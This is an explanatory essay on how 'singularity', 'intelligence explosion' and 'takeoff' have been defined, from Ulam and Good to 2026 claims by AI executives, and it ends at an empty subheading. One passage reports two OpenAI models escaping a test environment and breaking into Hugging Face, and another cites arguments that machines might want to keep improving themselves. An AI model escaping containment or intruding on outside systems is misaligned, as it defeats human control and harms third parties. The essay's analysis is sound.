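# Singularity, intelligence explosion and takeoff: what the terms mean and why they are used inconsistently

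## The basic ideas behind the terms

Singularity, intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement and takeoff are terms for ways artificial intelligence (AI) might advance very quickly, perhaps too quickly for people to keep up. A singularity is, roughly, a time when technological progress becomes so rapid that it transforms human life. In an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps make better AI, which then helps even more. A takeoff is the period between two levels of AI capability or impact, for example between a machine as capable as a person and one far more capable than anyone.

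These definitions are rough because people use the terms loosely. AISafety.info, a website that explains the risks of advanced AI to newcomers, warns that the terms' meanings overlap and have sometimes changed, depending on who used them and when. Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, a newspaper guide from July 2026, credits the statistician I. J. Good with having described the singularity in 1965, although Good's own phrase was "intelligence explosion". That slip matters little, but the choice of word matters more when the head of an AI company announces that the singularity has arrived, and one listener takes this as a claim about machines that redesign themselves and another as a claim about the pace of science.

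### AGI and superintelligence as milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Writers usually treat AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* follows that order and notes that superintelligence has no universally agreed technical threshold.

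Authors set different thresholds for AGI and superintelligence. Shivam records that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had in effect already arrived. Judging that claim requires knowing which tasks Huang counts and how well a machine must do them. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, defines superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". A machine slightly better than people at everything would meet his definition but not the one above, which requires a large margin. A machine far better than people at everything except comedy would meet only the definition above.

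Another question is whether speed alone can make a mind superintelligent. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. Even the weak kind would be powerful, since a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. But Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. An author who counts a faster mind as superintelligence may therefore say it has arrived well before an author who requires a better kind of mind.

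Some critics deny that human and machine intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, argue that AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. If they are right, a system might surpass every mathematician years before it could match an ordinary office worker, and "the date of AGI" would depend on which of these achievements counted as AGI. The milestones can still be useful, but only if the people using them specify the tasks and the standard of performance.

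### Feedback loops and exponential growth

A feedback loop is a process whose outputs become its inputs. In a savings account, for example, interest is added to the balance, so the balance earns more interest the next year. In AI, the output is a system that can write code or run experiments, and that work is an input to building the next system. Every term in this group assumes such a loop, except "singularity" and "takeoff" in their broadest senses.

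A feedback loop leads to runaway growth only if each round contributes enough to the next. The mathematician John von Neumann made this point in 1949, in lectures on automata (self-operating machines) that build other automata. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) quotes the lectures as a precursor of the intelligence explosion. Below a certain level of complexity, von Neumann argued, each machine can only build something simpler than itself, so the line dies out. Above that level, each machine can build one more complex than itself, and the process can "become explosive".

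Economists who doubt an intelligence explosion often focus on this quantity. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of progress has required more research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On this view, AI could still help to build AI, but the feedback loop would be too weak to cause an explosion.

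If each round returns a constant proportion of what went in, the result is exponential growth: the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long it takes to double, and under exponential growth it never changes. For a quantity that starts at Q₀ and has doubling time T, the amount after time t is

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T).

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 512 after nine years and 1,024 after ten. The tenth year adds 512, which is more than the 511 added over the first nine years combined. Someone who started paying attention in the tenth year might well conclude that a new era had just begun, even though the quantity had doubled every year from the start.

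Exponential growth can be slow, even though people often use "exponential" to mean "fast" in conversation. A sum that grows by one per cent a year grows exponentially but takes about seventy years to double. An exponential curve also has no point at which an explosion starts, so a writer who wants to date the start has to use another criterion, either when the doubling time became shorter or when the machines reached some level of ability.

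### Onset date and duration

The onset date is the calendar date on which rapid progress begins, and the duration is how long that progress lasts. Readers easily confuse the two because "soon" and "sudden" sound alike, and because people alarmed by an early onset are often alarmed by a short duration too.

Vinge treated onset and duration separately. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, the world would already be in the post-human era. If the onset came in 2030, the last year in his range, it would be late, but the transition would still take only weeks.

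Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a singularity with an early onset and a long duration. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) reproduces the speech he gave to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026. He told the economists and bankers there that the singularity had begun that year and that they should expect science as a whole to speed up over the coming years. If, purely for illustration, this process took ten years, it would end in 2036, six years after Vinge's late and abrupt version had finished. A singularity that starts earlier can therefore finish later, so comparing who expects it sooner requires specifying whether one means its start or its finish.

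The difference between onset date and duration matters in practice because the onset date determines how long a government has to prepare, while the duration determines how long it has to react once the process is under way. A person might be calm about the onset date but frightened by the duration.

The onset and duration of a takeoff both depend on the capability levels between which one measures. Suppose AI begins to speed up research noticeably in 2026, reaches AGI in 2034 and becomes superintelligence in 2035. An author who measures from AGI to superintelligence will report a takeoff that began in 2034 and lasted one year, while an author who measures from the first noticeable speed-up will report one that began in 2026 and lasted nine years, although both are describing the same events. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, avoided capability levels by defining a "slow takeoff"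 by how quickly world output doubles.

The onset may also be hard to recognize while it is happening. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", with the event still ahead. By late July Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had both said humanity was already in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in remarks that The Week reprints, compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return without seeing anything nearby change. If the comparison is apt, people may agree on the onset date only in retrospect, and sincere observers could disagree about it for years without being wrong about the technology.

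### Who introduced or redefined which term

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam did not say when the conversation took place, so 1958 is only the date of the report. Both men were mathematicians, and they took the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam's account of the remark does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge noticed this and suggested that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

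The term "explosion" has a separate origin. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur once people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one. The full phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from his later and more famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965.

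Several communities have used the terms since then, beginning with futurists such as Vinge. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his essay on a mailing list, where one of the first topics was whether ordinary humans could understand posthumans at all. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, then introduced "singularity" to a general audience and dated the merging of human and machine intelligence to 2045.

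Writers on AI safety forums were more interested in the mechanism. Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the intelligence explosion as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", which means using intelligence to make more intelligence. In a reply to a critic, Muehlhauser (2012) defined the term more loosely, requiring only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. These writers also argue the most about hard, soft, fast and slow takeoffs. AISafety.info reports that the older term "singularity" is no longer used much by people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

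Philosophers have kept the term "intelligence explosion" and distinguished between the developments that might follow it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" separately. Economists tend to translate the other terms into their own vocabulary of growth rates, research productivity and diminishing returns.

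Company executives have recently started using "singularity", a word that safety researchers had dropped. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman's remark on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", and explains the term as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Altman had been more guarded a year earlier, in a June 2025 essay that described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code with complete autonomy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined their terms.

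Scientists also use these terms in public. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports a warning from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

| Date | Who | Term | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Ulam, reporting von Neumann | Singularity | A point in the acceleration of technology past which human affairs cannot go on as before |
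| 1959 | Good | "Explosion" | A good enough machine designs a better one and takes over the problems of science |
| 1965 | Good | Intelligence explosion | Machines that far surpass any human intellect design still better machines |
| 1993 | Vinge | Singularity | The creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and the runaway that follows |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Singularity | A merging of human and machine intelligence, around 2045 |
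| 2012 | Muehlhauser | Intelligence explosion | A program improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans |
| 2018 | Christiano | Slow takeoff | World output doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year |
| March 2025 | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology explosion, industrial explosion | Developments distinct from the intelligence explosion itself |
| June 2025 | Altman | Recursive self-improvement | A "larval version", short of AI that rewrites itself unaided |
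| July 2026 | Altman | Singularity | A period that has already begun |
| September 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and others | Intelligence explosion | What the automation of AI research could trigger |
| October 2026 | Clark | Singularity | AI drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole |

Even people who follow the subject closely conflate these terms. The preface to Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) describes a widespread belief among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety advocates in a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM" (slang for a sudden takeoff) that creates a technological singularity. Readers will naturally take these three terms to refer to a single event. Yet Ulam's singularity doesn't require AI, Vinge's requires superhuman intelligence, and a takeoff in Christiano's sense shows up in statistics on world output.

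This history raises three questions. What does each author mean by each term? Which distinctions remain if we describe the events without using the terms? How much of the disagreement over when advanced AI will come and how dangerous it will be is about words?

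## Singularity: acceleration, unpredictability or superintelligence

"The singularity" can mean accelerating technological change, a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, or the arrival of a mind smarter than any human. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, ordinary inventions could accelerate technological change without a superhuman mind, or such a mind could appear after decades of steady progress. The three meanings are easier to distinguish in the texts that introduced them than in later summaries, which tend to conflate them.

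### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered this subject through one sentence in Ulam's long obituary of von Neumann, a sentence paraphrasing a conversation between the two men. Ulam did not say which of them came up with the word. He referred to changes in "the mode of human life" as well as technology, and wrote only that they gave the "appearance of approaching" a singularity. He gave no date or mechanism and did not say whether the change would be welcome.

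Just before the remark, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". If the two thoughts belonged together, the singularity was a change in what people do and care about rather than a takeover by machines.

Later authors quoted Ulam's sentence but interpreted it in different ways. Vinge read it as a comment on ordinary progress. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), omits the words about the mode of human life and credits von Neumann with observing that progress is exponential. Ulam wrote only "ever accelerating", and progress can accelerate without being exponential. *The Technological Singularity*, by the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), treats the sentence as the canonical statement of a turning point in history.

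Someone who accepts only this sentence is not committed to much, since an English handloom weaver in 1800 could have said the same about the factories and been right.

### Vinge and the failure of prediction

Vinge made the bolder claim that progress would cross a definite threshold, the creation of a mind greater than ours, beyond which humans could not foresee what would happen.

Vinge argued that animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which tests each variation on living creatures. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would run such simulations faster still, and Vinge concluded that it would begin a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

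The argument also needs the premise that people cannot predict a mind much more intelligent than their own. Vinge, a science-fiction writer, supported this partly by reporting that writers in the genre who extrapolated technology carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". This is evidence that such a future is hard to write convincing fiction about, which is weaker than showing that it is impossible to forecast. Still, it is hard to imagine a chimpanzee predicting the stock exchange, and cases like this make the premise plausible.

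Besides AI, Vinge listed three other routes to the threshold: large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Later accounts often omit these. For example, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Riemer and Peter write that the term "has a precise meaning" and credit Vinge with a definition in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself. That definition excludes people with improved brains, whom Vinge included.

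Vinge described a future that would not meet his definition of a singularity, despite its technological marvels. In it, hardware becomes enormously powerful, but nobody manages to automate its design, so nothing ever wakes up and progress levels off. People would probably remember this period as a golden age.

Vinge (2005) later put the point more mildly in his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, describing what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". That makes unpredictability a matter of degree, so a forecaster could go on working after the singularity, with wider margins of error.

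### Kurzweil's smooth curves

Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and has such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He expected people to merge with their machines, so that the world afterwards would be "still human" though its inhabitants had outgrown their biology.

He also said that growth rates would remain finite and that, mathematically, there would be "no discontinuity, no rupture". The change would look like a rupture only to people with unenhanced brains. Those who had merged with the technology would be intelligent enough to follow it, so they would not face the wall that Vinge described.

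Smooth curves were what allowed Kurzweil to give dates. He estimated that the pace at which one fundamental technical approach replaces another doubles every decade. From this he inferred that the next twenty-five years would bring a century's worth of progress at the current rate. The sum works if each decade counts at the rate it has reached by its end:

10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100.

If the rate of progress instead climbs smoothly through each decade, the same twenty-five years yield roughly sixty-seven years' worth, a third less. Kurzweil expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, which means conversing so well that nobody can tell them from a person. That is about fifteen years before his date for the singularity.

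Kurzweil's historical evidence was a set of fifteen lists of key events, running from the origin of life to recent technology. On every list the gaps between events shrink towards the present, and Kurzweil took this agreement as proof that the trend did not depend on his own selection. But all fifteen lists were compiled by people living at the recent end of the timeline, who remember recent events in more detail. Kurzweil counted the personal computer and the World Wide Web as separate milestones fourteen years apart, though a historian in the year 3000 might well count them as one.

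Journalists sometimes attribute Vinge's idea to Kurzweil. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, wrote that Kurzweil's version involves an "unmistakable break" after which nobody can predict technological progress. Kurzweil did say that the change would appear abrupt to people today. But he also published a timetable running to 2045, so he plainly thinks technological progress can be predicted at least until then.

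### Yudkowsky's three schools

In the most influential attempt to sort out these meanings, Yudkowsky (2007) divided talk of the singularity into three schools. He attributed to each a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes further.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive | Kurzweil |
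| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that technology has made smarter can improve intelligence further, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away at the speed of electronics and yields superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

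The core claims are compatible, since one can believe that change is speeding up, that it will soon produce minds better than ours, and that those minds will speed it up further. But the strong claims contradict each other, as Yudkowsky showed with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law past the creation of smarter-than-human AI to predict a figure for 2099. The event-horizon school must reject the figure because it holds that nobody can know anything about that time. The explosion school must reject the figure because it expects progress to outpace Moore's law once electronic minds are doing the work.

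The event-horizon and explosion schools also contradict each other. The explosion school predicts that a runaway loop will produce superintelligence, which is a claim about the world after smarter-than-human minds exist. The strong form of the event-horizon view holds that no one can make such predictions.

Part of the conflict goes away if an outcome can be predicted without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it will move, you must play chess at its level. Yet a beginner who cannot foresee a single move can still predict with great confidence that Deep Blue will beat him. Likewise, one might predict that a superintelligence will achieve its aims without knowing how. This makes the other two schools compatible with the event horizon, but only if the future is no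 longer said to be "absolutely" unpredictable, a claim Vinge had in effect given up two years earlier. Yudkowsky belonged to the explosion school, and he may have attributed to its rival a more extreme claim than its main advocate held.

Smooth curves and an explosion are harder to reconcile, because progress will either stay on the old curve or leave it once smarter-than-human AI arrives. Kurzweil could reply that his curves already bend upwards, since he thinks the rate of exponential growth is itself growing. But he fitted them to a history in which humans did all the inventing. Proponents of an intelligence explosion doubt that the same curves will hold once AI takes over that work, and past data cannot settle the question.

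Yudkowsky complained that people mash the schools into "Singularity paste". The wiki of LessWrong, an internet forum he founded, adopts his division and says that "Singularity" on the forum mostly means the intelligence explosion.

### Nine meanings, or three conditions

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature, where Yudkowsky had found three schools:

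- accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster;
- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of better tools;
- an intelligence explosion;
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route;
- a prediction horizon, past which present knowledge is no guide;
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, for which one biological precedent is the joining of single cells into bodies;
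- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings both higher payoffs and more instability until a crisis comes;
- an inflexion point, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow down;
- infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible.

Some of these meanings are nearly opposites. If the singularity is an inflexion point, it is the moment when acceleration ends. In Sandberg's equation for this case, knowledge grows in proportion both to what people already know and to what remains for them to discover, so it grows fastest when they know half of everything there is to know. A believer in accelerating change would see the fastest progress in history at that date and expect it to get faster. Yudkowsky had dismissed the inflexion-point definition for another reason, which was that it doesn't explain why anybody should care about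 that moment.

Sandberg also described a case in which superintelligence arrives with no acceleration at all, a sketch he credits to Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows in a straight line:

Y(t) = a + bt,

where a is the starting level and b the gain per year. Suppose that nearly all people score between 95 and 105 on some scale, and that machines start at 20 and gain 5 points a year. For fifteen years the machines are below everyone. In the next two they pass the whole human range, from the dullest person to the cleverest, and observers who had stopped paying attention are astonished. The machines gained 5 points in each of those years, exactly as before. Vinge would have his singularity, while a believer in accelerating change would search the data for any acceleration and find none.

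Sandberg added that a singularity might be local (confined to one group or machine) or global, and that it might unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Combining the nine meanings with these two scopes and four timescales gives seventy-two possible singularities, though not all are coherent. He also noted that authors fail to say whether they mean a point or a process, and that Vinge's essay mixes several of the nine meanings.

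Eden instead looked for what the accounts share. He concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has three characteristics: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Vinge's essay contains all three. Kurzweil's account fits only if an apparent discontinuity counts, because he denied there would be a real one. Eden also allowed the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to decades, which stretches the word, since a break in history that takes thirty years is hard to distinguish from fast change.

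The formula does have one practical use. Because it joins three conditions, anyone who claims that the singularity has arrived must show that all three hold.

### "In the singularity": the claims of 2025 and 2026

Recent statements by heads of AI companies show how much depends on which meaning of "singularity" is used. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". Fortune (2025) quoted his further remark that the approach to superintelligence was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". On 20 May 2026, Hassabis said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity and, according to Shivam, described the progress of current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. On 22 July, Musk posted "We are in the Singularity", an argument he had been making since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human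 history is here*. Altman's podcast remark followed on 25 July.

The verdict on these claims changes with the definition:

| Meaning | "We are in the singularity" (Altman, Musk) | "In the foothills" (Hassabis) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is accelerating | True, and true in 2005 as well | False, because the climb began long ago |
| Technology has irreversibly transformed human life (Kurzweil) | False so far | Untestable for now |
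| A greater-than-human mind exists (Vinge) | True for many tasks, false for all of them | Untestable for now |
| Prediction has failed (Vinge) | False on present evidence | Untestable for now |
| AI improves itself in a runaway loop (Good) | False as of August 2026 | Untestable for now |
| Humanity has passed a point of no return | Untestable | Untestable |
| Superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity together (Eden) | False | Untestable for now |

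Altman and Musk have the best case if "singularity" means acceleration. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that an AI agent can complete about half the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. Shivam reports that this length rose from about four minutes for a leading model of March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, doubling about every three months. But in this sense the claim is not new. It has been true for at least two decades, and Kurzweil was also right when he wrote in 2005 that "we are now in the early stages of this transition". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected this meaning: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

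If the test is whether life has changed beyond recognition, Altman's own essay counts against him, because he remarked in it on how normal things still felt. Axios argues that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories might take far longer to reach daily life, since companies, governments and workers adapt slowly. The Week reports that Gary Marcus pointed to employers who boast that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly hire people again. None of this is evidence for or against Kurzweil's date of 2045.

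Whether a greater-than-human mind exists depends on how one counts. Musk later said that "AI is already superhuman at many things", and few would dispute it. But a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, so being superhuman at many things cannot be sufficient unless one says which things, or how many. Vinge's definition is also hard to apply here because he expected the post-human era within a month or two of the event. That era had not begun by October 2026, more than two months after Altman's remark, when Clark was explaining the singularity to economists and bankers.

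Prediction also seems to be working fairly well. Fortune also quoted Altman's forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". According to Shivam, in July 2026 mathematicians checked a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for decades. Someone had found the counterexample with the help of an Anthropic model. Altman has continued to make dated forecasts, which would be odd if he believed he had entered a period when forecasting fails. One successful guess a year ahead is weak evidence, and a run of bad guesses would not prove that forecasting had stopped working, since people made bad guesses about technology long before computers.

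Several replies to Altman judged his claim by the standard of an intelligence explosion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been met. He noted that Altman had said the month before that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while in use. He compared working with one to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". In August, Axios likewise reported that humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

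In the University of Sydney article, Riemer and Peter made the objection about learning more sharply. A language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but they learned nothing from it. This is a good objection to the idea of a single machine that grows cleverer as it runs. It is weaker against Good's idea of machines that design better machines, because a model with fixed settings could still help to design its successor.

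Commentators drew opposite conclusions from that same break-in. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman and said that AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escape was only part of a singularity. AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were trying to complete a task that humans had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The economist Ajay Agrawal took a similar view, arguing that AI systems "do not want anything". Barrat and Jackson appear to agree about what the models did, but they disagree about whether a singularity requires machines with purposes of their own. Ulam and Kurzweil never made that a condition. Vinge came closest to doing so, because he thought a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than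 people are the tools of rabbits.

The phrase "event horizon" carries two ideas. Eden uses it both for a boundary that outsiders cannot see past and for one that nothing can recross. Yudkowsky meant the limit on seeing when he named a school of thought after it. Altman's "past the event horizon" makes better sense as a claim that there is no going back, which could be true even if every forecast about AI continued to come true. Bostrom's falling traveller notices nothing on the way in, so the absence of visible change is not evidence for or against Altman's claim. Marcus thinks Altman is wrong, and says that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" but are too greedy to do so. That objection concerns politics as much as technology, and nobody could test it without trying to shut AI off.

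Hassabis's foothill metaphor avoids most of these difficulties by putting the event in the future. Foothills lead to a mountain, so whether his claim is true depends on what follows and how soon. It will prove true if superintelligence arrives in 2030, and false if progress stalls for fifty years.

### Singularities without a moment

Earlier writers also described a gradual singularity, so Altman's "gentle" version is less of a retreat than it may seem. Shivam suggests that Altman and his peers use the word differently from the people who coined it, which is unfair at least on the question of gradualness. Kurzweil's singularity was a period from the start. In his 2005 slides, Vinge described a "soft takeoff" in which the transition takes years and people may argue about exactly when it began and ended, and he named Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as authors who had described one.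 Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, since a sudden transition seemed to him more like a natural disaster and he found it very hard to be optimistic about that.

So Altman could be right even though nobody can give a date for the singularity. Even some of his critics accept that it could be gradual. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, said that a "gentler singularity" might already be under way in work and research, though he saw no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. Marcus doubts that there will ever be a "single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity.

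Altman has not kept to the gradual picture himself. On the podcast he followed his remark about being in the singularity with "This is the moment", but a gradual singularity has no single moment. A larger problem is that when the beginning of a process is disputed, a speaker can say "we are in it" at almost any date, as Kurzweil nearly did in 2005. The claim is informative only if the speaker also says how far the process has gone. Altman's essay, which described "larval" self-improvement, came closer to doing that than his podcast remark, because it at least said what had not happened yet.

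## Intelligence explosion: Good's argument and its later versions

"Intelligence explosion" originally had a more definite meaning than "singularity" because it named the conclusion of an argument, which Good made in three sentences. Later authors kept his phrase but changed what sets the explosion off, how fast it must go and where it must end. Some also merge the two terms. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) credits von Neumann with calling the intelligence explosion a singularity, although Ulam's report of his conversation with von Neumann mentions no intelligent machines.

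### Good's argument step by step

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reprints the paragraph in which Good made his case. With one unstated premise added, it runs as follows:

1. Someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", which far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
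4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and the process repeats.
5. Each round improves the next designer by enough to keep the process going (unstated).
6. So there is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but without the unstated premise it might not. Suppose the ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale and designs a successor that scores 110. That successor designs a machine that scores 115, which designs one that scores 117.5, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine in the series designs a better one, but none reaches 120.

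A smaller gap in the argument is that Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", meaning one person at a time, but the companies that build AI systems employ thousands of people. A machine could outthink each of those employees and still design worse machines than they do together. Running many copies of it might make up the difference, but Good's paragraph doesn't mention copies.

Good also went from saying that the machine "could" design better machines to saying that an intelligence explosion "would" follow, which assumes that somebody wants the better machines. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, thinks disinclination is the most likely thing to stop the process, though not a very likely one. Everitt and colleagues argue that the machines themselves might want to continue, because self-improvement makes nearly any goal easier to achieve.

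Good started from a machine already far above human level. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), started from AI about as intelligent as a person. He argued that people would probably build such an AI by an "extendible method", one they can readily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children isn't an extendible method, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer may not be one either, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. But programming and machine learning probably are, and extending them past the human level would produce what Chalmers called AI+, a system more intelligent than any human. Repeating the step would lead to AI++, which is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers made all of this conditional on no "defeater"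 getting in the way. Hutter's list of defeaters from Chalmers's paper includes diminishing returns, disasters and deliberate prevention.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), also started from human-level AI. They pointed out that software has advantages over an equally clever brain, because people can copy software, edit it and run it on more hardware. A human-level program might therefore not stay at human level for long. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the route from human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, so their explosion begins earlier than Good's.

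Popular accounts sometimes move the start earlier still. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* credits Good and Alan Turing with seeing that progress would speed up once AI "began to help with AI research itself". A program that finds bugs in a researcher's code does that, so on this account the first condition for an explosion was met long ago, while Good's condition, a smarter-than-human machine, still hasn't been met. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, distinguishes the two. It quotes Good on the first smarter-than-human machine and reports that only some observers regard today's AI-assisted research as an early stage of that scenario.

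### How much each round must return

Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". As Yudkowsky quotes it, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The meaning depends on the units of δ. If δ is a number of points, a series that starts at 100 and 110 continues to 120 and 130, and reaches 300 after twenty generations. If δ is a percentage, the same series continues to 121 and 133, and reaches about 673. Under either reading, the thesis sets no limit on how long a generation takes, so it could be true even if each improvement took ten thousand years.

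Yudkowsky described the returns on reinvested thinking using k, a quantity from nuclear physics that measures the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The chain reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if it is above one. He then described three futures by analogy.

In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. Yudkowsky supposes that returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that invests 100 units of thought gets back about 4.61 units (using natural logarithms). If it adds those to the original 100 and reinvests the total, it gets back 4.65, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one, as it has been for the world economy. AIs take over more and more of the work, growth speeds up gradually, and people have some chance to react. He uses the term "intelligence explosion" only when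 k is far above one and the returns come back quickly.

The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that came out late. If the other neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI development, the corresponding delay is the time needed to design, train and test a new system. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that researchers have neglected this delay.

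Yudkowsky's case for a large k rests partly on human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain apparently did not become drastically harder. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also covers only natural selection in a single lineage, which may be unrepresentative because it produced the people studying the question. His other argument seems stronger. Humans have used farming, science and computers to improve almost everything except their own brains, so the history of human progress may be a poor guide to minds that can rebuild themselves.

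### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

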